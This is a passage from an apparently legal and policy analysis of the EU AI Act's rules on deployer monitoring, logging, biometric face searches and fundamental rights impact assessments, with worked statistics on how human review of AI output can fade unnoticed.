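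The threshold for breaches of fundamental rights will probably exclude most of the harm caused by fading oversight. The Act's definition covers any breach of EU law intended to protect these rights, but the Commission would count only significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. It wants to spare authorities from handling many reports that require no action. This concern is sensible, and Dekker similarly worries about signals getting lost. But a bank whose officers have tired produces a few more wrong refusals each week, to people who have nothing in common. Each refusal is too small to report, and the bank will see a pattern only if it looks for one.

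The Act also doesn't require anyone to report errors that reviewers catch, or a decline in how many they catch. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, all of which are problems with the system itself. Rasmussen observed that in industrial plants, people see nothing go wrong when one defence fails and the others hold. A reporting duty that applies only after serious harm can't reveal that kind of failure.

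Organisations may disagree about whether to report even serious harm. A key problem, according to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), is that the "serious" threshold is hard to apply uniformly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

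### Special rules for banks and police

Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank apparently still has to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents. Whether the exception weakens oversight depends on what financial supervisors ask for. Banks already have internal auditors and risk departments, so they are better placed than most deployers to test whether loan officers catch errors. But if supervisors treat the system as another statistical model and ask only about its accuracy, banks will have no more reason than other deployers to test the officers.

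Financial firms may also have less to report under the Act. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 limits its reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission's draft applies this to financial companies that must report major IT incidents. Under the draft, they would still have to report, for example, a model that systematically refuses loans to people from mainly minority neighbourhoods because it uses postcodes.

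Police forces don't have to pass on sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exception shouldn't cover the statistics that matter most for Spain's VioGén. Publishing how often officers raise a score, or how many women with low scores later suffered harm, would hardly endanger a trial. A provider could learn from individual case files which danger signs its questions miss, but the police may have good grounds to withhold those files.

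### Why the override rate can mislead

A deployer that wants to monitor its reviewers will probably start with the override rate, because the software can usually count it automatically. Three quantities determine this rate. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overrule. The override rate r is then

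r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts justified overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. The bank example in the first section assumed that officers never overruled a correct recommendation, so f was zero, but in practice they sometimes will.

Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 80% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. The override rate is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.95%. The table shows the results for 10,000 recommendations when one or more of these percentages change.

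| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed | Correct ones overruled | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 500 | 400 | 100 | 95 | 4.95% |
| Catch rate falls to 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 95 | 2.95% |
| System's error rate halves | 250 | 200 | 50 | 98 | 2.98% |
| Catch rate falls to 40% and reviewers overrule 3.1% of correct recommendations | 500 | 200 | 300 | 295 | 4.95% |

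In the second and third rows the override rate is almost the same, but reviewers miss 300 errors in one and 50 in the other. A manager who sees the rate fall from about 5% to about 3% can't tell which has happened. The manager may well prefer to believe that the system has improved, especially if the vendor has just released an update.

The last row is arguably worse, because the override rate doesn't change. Reviewers overrule recommendations as often as before but in the wrong cases, much as the professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A bank that set its officers an override target could easily cause this, because the quickest way to meet the target is to reject some recommendations at random.

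The override rate is still worth recording, since a sudden change is a reason to investigate. But more data of the same kind won't solve the problem, because there are three unknown quantities and only one equation.

### Measuring the catch rate

One solution is for the bank to have experienced officers independently re-review a random sample of finished cases. They decide each case without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's decision, because they might defer to either if they saw it. Comparing the three results lets the bank estimate every quantity in the formula, including the system's error rate, and so tell erosion from improvement.

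The drawback is the amount of work. To find 24 errors, the bank has to re-review about 480 files if 5% of recommendations are wrong, and about 2,400 if only 1% are. The second officer can also be mistaken, and in lending or recruitment people may reasonably disagree about the right answer.

Planted errors, like the pictures of weapons that airports insert into baggage scans, require far fewer cases because the bank already knows which recommendations are wrong. With 24 planted errors, a team that catches 80% will find about 19 on average, and a team that catches 40% will find about ten. If the bank plants 24 errors at each of two dates, comparing the results will usually reveal a fall of this size across the team, with a statistically significant difference about four times in five.

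Slow declines are harder to detect. To reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%, the bank would need about 290 planted errors at each date. Suppose the rate starts at 80% and falls by ten points a year, and the bank plants 24 errors every January. Most of the yearly changes will look like chance. After four years the rate will be 40%, but a bank that compares each test only with the previous one may never see an alarming result. It will probably notice the decline if it compares each test with the first. That requires keeping the first result for years, which the Act's six-month minimum for logs doesn't ensure.

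Article 26(5) requires neither method. A provider could make them part of the duty by including them in the instructions for use, and the Commission could recommend them in its guidelines on Article 26. Until one of them does so, a plausible reading of the monitoring duty lets a deployer comply without measuring c.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" for more than five years from 2013 without recognising the harm it caused. The authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks whether they are entitled to it, and the model helped choose which claims staff should examine. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave new ones a risk score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Until 2018,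 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

According to Amnesty, the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they could check a family's paperwork but not the reasons for its score. An official who cleared a family would not have learned that the model had selected it partly because the mother was a foreigner. A later correction also didn't undo the selection, since flagged families could lose their payments while the authority investigated.

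The model was only one part of the scandal, and removing it would not have ended the others. A separate anti-fraud team pursued childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small shortfalls or missing documents, which left many families owing tens of thousands of euros.

The authority was warned in March 2017, when one of its own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. It did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of about 230 families in the same affair. Parents also went to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019, so officials could take their victories as confirmation that they were right. These signals concerned the treatment of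 parents rather than the model, so someone would have had to connect them with how the authority selected its cases.

Outsiders, including lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament, eventually did much of that work. The Dutch data protection authority found in July 2020 that the use of nationality in the risk model had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the handling of the benefits had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), again found failures in all three branches of the state and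 warned that such a scandal could recur.

None of these inquiries was designed to measure how often reviewers caught errors, so the case can't show that reviewers became less attentive over the years. They had so little information that they may never have been effective. The case is better evidence about whether an organisation that monitors its own system will recognise harm.

The AI Act didn't exist at the time, so we can only speculate about what Article 26(5) would have triggered. If the Act had applied, the model would probably have been high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The tax authority would have had to monitor the model, but based on instructions it had written itself. If these had told staff to check how often flagged claims contained mistakes, the results could have looked good, because a model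 that discriminates against foreigners can still be better than chance at finding incorrect claims.

The duty to suspend might have applied from the start, since the authority knew that nationality was an input. But it is doubtful that the authority would have acted, because the people who knew about the input apparently didn't see it as a reason to stop, and the authority's response to its own lawyer in 2017 doesn't suggest that it was looking for reasons to suspend the system.

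The discrimination would probably also have counted as a serious incident under the Commission's draft, which gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. A report would have brought the matter to an outside authority, perhaps years before 2020. But someone inside would first have had to compare the scores of Dutch and foreign applicants across many files, because the problem was not visible in any single file.

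The tax authority built the model itself, so in this counterfactual it would have been both provider and deployer. It would have had all the duties in Articles 72 and 73, and would also have had to meet the Act's requirements on training data and on designing the system so that people can oversee it. The data and design requirements might have done more than Article 26(5), because they would have obliged the authority to look for bias before launch and to give officials some way to interpret the scores. But staff who noticed a problem would have had to report it to their own employer, because there was no separate provider.

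## Keeping logs, and the yearly reports on police face searches

Finding the bias in the Dutch benefits model would have required comparing the scores of many families, which was possible only if the tax authority had kept them. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a breakdown or a prompt complaint, but a gradual decline in human checking can take much longer to notice. Police forces that search recorded footage for faces must also report to outside authorities every year, and these reports can outlast the logs.

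### What the system records and who keeps it

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the article unchanged. The article requires systems to log whatever is relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5), but it doesn't list the events. A credit-scoring system might record the time of each application, the data it received, the score, the model version and any error messages.

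The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. These systems must log at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

Whoever controls the logs must keep them. A hospital that runs a system on its own servers will usually control the logs and must keep them under Article 26(6). If a recruitment firm uses a CV tool through a website, the vendor may hold the logs, and Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for the same six-month minimum. The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. But neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) expressly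 entitles a deployer to logs that the provider holds, so a firm that wants to study its own recruiters' habits may have to negotiate access before it signs the contract.

Providers must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. An inspector in the eighth year could read how the designers meant people to oversee the system but might find no logs from the first seven years.

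### Whether logs cover the overseer

Outside biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't mention the people who check the output. A CV-screening tool might log that applicant 311 received a score of 42 at 10:03, while the recruiter's rejection at 10:04 is recorded in separate HR software. Both records may be complete, but nobody can calculate an override rate without joining them. Even for biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match but doesn't have to include whether they agreed with it or how long they looked at it.

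The international draft standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, gives more attention to users. The version in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a "user override event" as an example of something a system might log, and has a clause on entries triggered by human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, describes these triggers as interventions by users or operators. A log of interventions alone would leave out reviewers who accept everything. The deployer also needs the number of recommendations people reviewed in order to calculate an override rate. To tell careful acceptance from a reflex, it needs something like the time the reviewer opened the file.

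The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, focuses more on the machine. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A bank's scoring system could pass that check in a month when the loan officers read none of the files. However, the draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so if the provider expects officers to open a file before deciding, an unopened file could be an event worth logging.

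Under both drafts, the choice of which events to log depends largely on the provider's view of the risks. The international draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the choice. If a deployer discovers in the third year that its reviewers skim files, reassessment helps because the provider could start logging how long each file stays open, but there would be no first-year data for comparison.

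A third draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight itself. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on testing for automation bias, reviewing oversight assignments, and overload and conflict. The Act is vague or silent on all of these. The test for automation bias could fill the gap Laux and Ruschemeier identified, if providers have to repeat it after sale.

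Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. All three drafts are behind the original schedule.

| Draft | Subject | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI logging in general | Final draft by June 2026, European publication forecast for June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Sent out for comment in May 2026, publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
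| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Public comment in Germany closed on 7 October 2026 |

In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard on quality management was cited on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

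If the European logging standard is published on its forecast date, the duties for Annex III systems will begin six months later. In that time, the Commission has to complete its review and providers have to adapt their software. Many providers will probably settle the design of their logs earlier, while no finished standard requires them to record anything about reviewers.

### How long to keep them

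Six months is the minimum. In the text on the European Commission's help desk, deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may be longer. If a hospital's imaging software misses a slow-growing tumour, the patient may not find out for two years, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't reconstruct what the software reported. Under the European draft standard, where harm is irreversible, deployers must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. That rule covers the tumour, but it gives no clear end date when a job applicant never learns that a tool wrongly rejected them.

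Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law's retention rules may apply instead.

Deployers also need to keep logs for longer to detect a slow decline in human checking. Suppose that a bank's loan officers catch 80% of the system's errors at the start and 40% after 24 months, and that the rate falls evenly in between. Throughout, the system is wrong in 5% of cases and officers overrule 1% of its correct recommendations. The formula in the previous section then gives an override rate of 4.95% at the start and 2.95% at the end. After six months the officers catch 70% of errors, but the override rate has fallen only to 4.45%.

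Such a small difference can easily be chance. If r₁ and r₂ are the override rates in the two months, the number of decisions the bank needs from each month is approximately

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The factor 7.85 is based on two common statistical choices, 80% power and 5% significance. This means the bank will detect a real change of this size four times in five, and will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed.

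| Months compared | Override rates | Decisions needed from each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 6 | 4.95% and 4.45% | About 28,000 |
| 0 and 12 | 4.95% and 3.95% | About 6,700 |
| 0 and 18 | 4.95% and 3.45% | About 2,800 |
| 0 and 24 | 4.95% and 2.95% | About 1,500 |

A bank that handles 1,500 applications a month can detect the decline if it still has the figures from month 0. If it compares only the first and last months of a six-month window, it has roughly a one in ten chance of detecting it. Waiting doesn't help if the bank deletes its logs after six months. In month 24 its oldest logs come from month 18, when the officers were already missing half the errors, so it would be comparing poor checking with slightly worse checking. NASA similarly compared each O-ring problem with the last one it had accepted.

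Keeping logs for longer helps even more if the bank also uses the months between the first and the last. By fitting a straight line through all 25 monthly override rates, the bank could detect the decline with about 330 decisions a month. With only months 0 to 6, it would need about 18,000 a month.

These figures assume that the system's accuracy stays constant. Without that assumption, the bank can tell from logs kept over a long period that something has changed, but not what. To find out, it could have old and new cases re-reviewed as described in the previous section, if it has kept the applicants' files as well as the logs.

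Data protection law limits how much the bank can keep, and the six-month minimum doesn't apply where that law provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require. The regulation sets no general retention period, so the bank has to justify the one it chooses. A calculation like the one above would reasonably justify keeping the date, the recommendation and the officer's decision for two years, but it would be a poor reason to keep every applicant's salary and address, which aren't used to calculate the override rate.

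Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to applicants, but the data remain personal as long as someone can link the codes back to them. Monthly totals are safer, and the bank can normally keep them after deleting the logs. The numbers of recommendations reviewed and overruled are enough to calculate the override rate. Totals for each officer would still be personal data, and staff may reasonably object to a permanent record of their clicks. Team totals avoid most of this problem. Article 26(6) covers only logs that the system generates automatically, so it doesn't require the bank to compile totals before deleting the logs.

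### Searching recorded footage for a face

Article 26(10) sets stricter rules for post-remote biometric identification, in which a system searches recorded material instead of scanning a live crowd. Its wording in Eduverse's consolidated text of July 2026 is the same as before the amendment.

Police need authorisation to search recorded footage, such as a week of video from a station, for the face of a specific person they are already looking for. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Police can request it beforehand or, at the latest, within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

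The police don't need authorisation when they first try to identify a potential suspect, as long as the search rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly connected with the crime. If a shop camera has filmed a robbery and the police compare the robber's face with their custody photographs, this exception probably applies. Such searches may well be the more common kind, and no outsider checks the request for them.

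Other safeguards apply to both kinds of search. The police must document each use in the relevant police file and, on request, show the record to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, leaving out sensitive operational data. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a threat or a missing person are unlawful. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* reproduces lawmakers' explanation that searches should be limited to particular people, places and times, and to a closed set of legally acquired footage.

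The police also may not take any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. They can appear to meet this rule by citing weak evidence that derives from the match as if it were independent support. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face search matched a blurred still from a shop's video to an old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor had also picked Williams out of a photo line-up, but the contractor had only watched the video, and police had included Williams in the line-up because of the match. Williams had not committed the theft. A settlement in 2024 barred the city's police from making arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Article 26(10) doesn't mention such line-ups, though a court could interpret "solely" to cover decisions based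 on them.

### Two people must confirm the match

Under Article 14(5), providers of remote biometric identification systems must also ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to give the people who oversee high-risk systems the necessary support, but Article 14(5) doesn't mention support.

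The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the fields where wrong matches can lead to arrest or detention. A stadium that lawfully used face recognition would always need two checkers, while the police in the same city might need only one. The exception could also reduce what the logs record, because the rule on recording who verified a match refers to the people who carry out the two-person check. If national law removes the second person, it is unclear whether the log must still name the first.

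Research on face matching gives lawmakers good reason to distrust a single checker. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and officers with longer service did no better than newer ones. But some officers were very accurate, so a police force might do better to select checkers by test than by seniority.

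Checking a computer's suggestions is harder still, because the software searches a huge database for the faces most similar to the one in question. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport staff who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. These tests used photographs, whereas detectives in a criminal investigation may have other evidence and more time.

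A second checker helps a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. If each wrongly accepts 14% of false matches, both will accept only about 2% of them. But the two will also lose more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 6% of those, at least one will reject nearly 12%. If the second checker simply follows the first, 14% of false matches still get through, even though two people have signed the police file. Actual results will usually lie in between, because a close lookalike can fool two people who work separately.

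Evidence from other fields suggests that second checks easily lose their independence. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on nurses observed giving medicines in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed some kind of double check on more than nine in ten of these, so an inspector counting signatures would have found excellent compliance. But only 36 of the checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had told the second what to expect or otherwise influenced the check, and these checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check.

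Experienced forensic examiners can make the same mistake. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through its database. One examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Spanish police then traced the print to another man, and the FBI released Mayfield after two weeks in custody. A committee that reviewed the case for the FBI concluded that knowledge of the first examiner's finding had tainted the later checks. The database search had also contributed, by picking out an unusually similar print from millions.

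The word "separately" in Article 14(5) should mean that the second checker can't see the first one's answer. The draft standard on human oversight has a clause on keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent, but DIN closed the consultation on the draft only in October, so it may still change. A provider could enforce independence in software by hiding the first answer until the second checker has entered theirs.

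A police force could then monitor how often its checkers disagree, which doesn't require knowing who was right. Suppose half of 1,000 suggested matches are false, each checker has the error rates of 14% and 6%, and the two work independently. They will disagree on about 177 matches. The real number would be lower, because both tend to struggle with the same faces. But if the number fell from 120 in the first year to 10 in the third, with similar footage and the same software, the second checker would probably have stopped checking. This calculation requires a record of each checker's answer, which the biometric logging rule doesn't require the system to keep.

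### What a yearly report can reveal

Under Article 26(10), police forces and any other deployers of these systems must send annual reports on their use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Of the duties in Article 26, this one seems best suited to exposing slow change. The reports are due every year, whether or not anyone in the force suspects a problem. The authorities are also outside the force, and they can compare the 2031 report with the 2028 one even if the force has deleted both years' logs and replaced the staff who wrote the first report.

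Whether the yearly reports show a trend depends on which figures they include, and the Act doesn't specify any. A force could report that it carried out 2,000 searches in one year and 4,000 in the next. An authority would learn that use had doubled, but not whether officers still examined the matches. It would learn more from the number of suggested matches that checkers rejected, though, like any override rate, this figure can also fall because the software has improved.

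The Act also allows reports to cover more than one deployment, and combining their figures can hide a decline. In this invented example, two units of one police force report how many suggested matches their checkers rejected.

| | 2028 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary unit | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Fraud unit | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1,800 of 3,000 (60%) |
| Combined report | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) |

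The burglary unit's checkers now reject half as many matches as before, which should prompt questions. The combined rate hasn't changed because the fraud unit, which has always rejected more matches, now runs most of the searches. An authority that saw only the last row would conclude that nothing had changed, so it would have no reason to ask for the individual police files, even though it could.

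The exclusion of sensitive operational data would rarely justify omitting a large unit's yearly totals. In a small unit with three searches a year, the totals might reveal an active investigation, so it is sensible to combine them with those of other units.

Member states may adopt stricter laws on these searches, and could use them to prescribe a standard form for the yearly reports. A useful form would include the number of searches and rejected matches, how often the two checkers disagreed, how often the police sought authorisation only after searching, and how often the authority refused it. A growing share of requests made after the search would suggest that the 48-hour allowance for urgent cases was becoming the normal procedure. Few refusals could mean that the police choose their searches carefully, or that the authority has stopped reading the requests.

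## Assessing the impact on fundamental rights before first use

Article 27 requires certain deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment describes how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how people will oversee it. It is the Act's broadest examination of what such a system may do to people, but it takes place only once, whereas police forces must report on their face searches every year. An authority or a court could later compare the deployer's practice with the assessment, so it could serve as a fixed benchmark.

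Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, writes that the European Commission's original proposal did not include this duty, which dismayed civil society, and that Parliament's amendment adding it was also contested. Parliament's 2023 text covered nearly all deployers of Annex III systems and would have banned them from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks. The final version covers fewer deployers and does not include this ban.

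### Who must write one

Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires public bodies and private entities that provide public services to assess these systems before deploying them, unless the systems are used in critical infrastructure. The Act's recitals give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Other organisations need an assessment only if they use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

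| Deployer and use | Assessment needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City that screens benefit claims | Yes | Public body |
| Private company that allocates social housing | Yes | Provides a public service |
| Bank that scores loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring |
| Bank that looks for payment fraud | No | The credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection |
| Insurer that prices health cover | Yes | Health insurance pricing |
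| Insurer that prices car cover | No | Only life and health insurance count |
| Retailer that ranks job applicants | No | Private employer |
| Public hospital with a surgical robot | No | High-risk under Annex I, not Annex III |

Most private employers are therefore exempt, although a large retailer's CV tool may reject more people in a year than a small town's benefits office serves. Data protection law will often require the retailer to assess the tool, but it doesn't require the assessment to follow Article 27's list. The recruiters in the earlier example, who went from ten minutes per application to two, might never have had to write down how they planned to review them.

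A private hospital that uses AI to hire nurses is a harder case. Hiring is not a public service, but Article 27 covers private organisations that provide public services, and the hospital is one of them. Read literally, the article requires an assessment for its hiring tool too.

### The six elements

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), summarises what the assessment must cover. The table applies the six elements to an imaginary city that uses AI to choose which benefit claims to investigate. For each element, the last column gives a gradual change that could make the entry out of date. The fifth element, in bold, concerns human oversight.

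| Element | The city's entry at first use | Possible change later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes in which the deployer will use the system | Choosing claims to investigate | Staff also use the score to decide which payments to delay |
| Period and frequency of use | Once for each new claim, for three years | The city rescores every claimant monthly |
| People and groups likely to be affected | New applicants | Existing claimants |
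| Specific risks of harm | The system wrongly flags migrants more often | It wrongly flags another group more often |
| **How the deployer implements human oversight** | A trained caseworker reviews every flagged claim before a payment stops | Caseworkers read only a summary |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A complaints team replies within four weeks | Replies take four months |

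The fifth element is a description of the "implementation" of oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". The word "implementation" suggests that the deployer should describe its actual arrangements and not just copy the manual. But the deployer doesn't have to show that the arrangements work, whereas Green would require that evidence before an agency relies on human oversight at all.

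The description is useful against drift only if it is detailed enough. Suppose the city's caseworkers spend 30 minutes on each flagged claim in the first year, and the time falls by a fifth every year. After five years they spend about ten minutes, but the written description is still true, as with the recruiters. If the city had written "at least 25 minutes per claim, and at least 75% of planted errors caught", the assessment would have been wrong by the second year, when the average fell to 24 minutes.

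Article 27 leaves that choice to the deployer, which has reason to prefer the vague version because a specific promise is easier to break and outsiders may see it. The deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority, and FRA notes that a summary of the findings also goes into a public EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. An authority that kept the city's notification from 2028 could use it at an inspection in 2033 to check whether the caseworkers still worked that way.

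### When a deployer has to update it

Under Article 27(2), the duty to carry out the assessment applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment it has already done or on one by the provider. If, during use, the deployer "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is no longer up to date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information.

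Reusing an earlier assessment saves work and may do little harm when describing the processes or the groups affected, but it is less suited to describing human oversight. For example, two offices in a city may use the same system and instructions and handle the same number of claims, but if the north office has twelve caseworkers and the south office has four, they won't review claims in the same way. The Act doesn't define "similar", but a careful authority would treat these as different cases. A provider's assessment is an even weaker source, because the provider can describe how people should oversee its product but hasn't observed how the south office works.

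The duty to update applies only if the deployer considers that something has changed. In the city with the shrinking review times, it is not clear who would make that judgment. The caseworkers adapt to their queue, their manager sees that targets are met, and the legal department that wrote the assessment has moved on to other systems. Because nobody has considered whether anything has changed, on a literal reading the city has no duty to update the assessment.

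This wording is weaker than the "reason to consider" that triggers suspension under Article 26(5). A deployer can have a reason without having acted on it, so an authority can point to complaints or figures the deployer already had. Lawmakers used the more objective phrase in Article 26 but not in the next article, and a deployer's lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate.

There are good arguments for the opposite reading, that a deployer cannot lawfully ignore a change it should have seen. The assessment exists to protect people from breaches of their rights, and it would lose much of its value if a deployer could keep an outdated one by never reviewing it. Deployers must also monitor the system under Article 26(5), so they should normally learn of changes in how it runs, and it would be odd if they could then decline to consider them. Public bodies must respect the EU's Charter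 of Fundamental Rights when they apply Union law, and general principles of EU law require them to examine the relevant facts with care. FRA's summary omits the deployer's opinion and states that deployers must update the assessment if any of its elements change. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026), however, keeps the word "considers".

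No court has decided between these readings. The stricter one is probably right for changes that the deployer would discover by carrying out its other duties, such as a new group of claimants or a jump in the number of complaints. It helps much less with fading oversight, because an authority that says the city should have noticed its caseworkers getting faster and less accurate has to identify a duty to check their work. The monitoring duty arguably covers only the system. The best candidate is the duty to give overseers the "necessary support", if a court reads it as a continuing duty.

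Even a deployer that notices the change only has to "update the information". It can do this by replacing "reviews every flagged claim" with "reviews a summary of every flagged claim". The document is then up to date, much as NASA's paperwork on the O-rings was, but the weaker check has become the official one. Parliament's 2023 text also relied on the deployer's judgement, but it required a new assessment, so somebody would at least have had to look at the risks again. The final text doesn't specify whether the deployer must send an updated version to the authority, so the authority may hold only the original, which could be useful because it records the stricter commitment.

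### The 2026 amendment and the draft template

The amendment kept these rules but changed how the fundamental rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing of personal data. Many deployers will need both. The old wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the fundamental rights assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment where the latter already met some of the obligations. Under the amended wording, the deployer may either refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or include the relevant parts in the fundamental rights assessment.

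This sensibly spares a city from describing the same database twice. If the deployer links to a living document, later revisions of the data protection assessment carry over, whereas three pages pasted from a 2027 version stay unchanged until somebody considers them outdated.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for much of the Act's implementation, has to produce a template for the assessment. As of early December 2026, only a draft exists. The Commission published it on 16 November, with contributions from FRA and a notice explaining matters such as which deployers need an assessment and when. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

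According to the Commission's announcement, the template follows the structure of Article 27(1) and will become an online tool. The announcement repeats the rule on updates but mentions no review date, and none of the article's six elements requires one. Deployers will have to use the finished template, so one added question, such as "When will you next check this description against practice, and who will do it?", would reach every bank, city and insurer that Article 27 covers. A template cannot create a new legal duty, but a deployer that wrote "June 2029" and then did not check would find it harder to argue that it had no occasion to consider a change. An online tool could also send a reminder on the date.

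ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had called for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to carry out the assessments. The consultation meets the first request. The Commission will have less than eleven months between the last comments and 2 December 2027, when the duty starts to apply.

### Two other laws on when to look again

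Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires an organisation, where necessary, to review whether it is processing data in accordance with its data protection assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk".

Unlike Article 27, the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, whatever the organisation thinks. That review checks whether practice still follows the assessment, whereas Article 27 has the deployer update the assessment to match practice. On the GDPR model, the city would compare the ten minutes that caseworkers now spend with the arrangements it originally assessed, and would have to explain any reduction. Under Article 27, it could simply record the ten minutes in an update.

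The GDPR clause also has weaknesses. "Where necessary" is vague, the clause sets no fixed interval for reviews, and someone still has to notice that the risk has changed. Official guidelines recommend reviewing data protection assessments continuously and reassessing them regularly, but only as good practice.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does set a fixed interval. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services, including effects on fundamental rights, at least once a year. They must also do so before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year. These rules remain in force, and the recitals to the 2026 amendment make the platforms' assessments and audits the first point of entry for examining AI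 built into such services.

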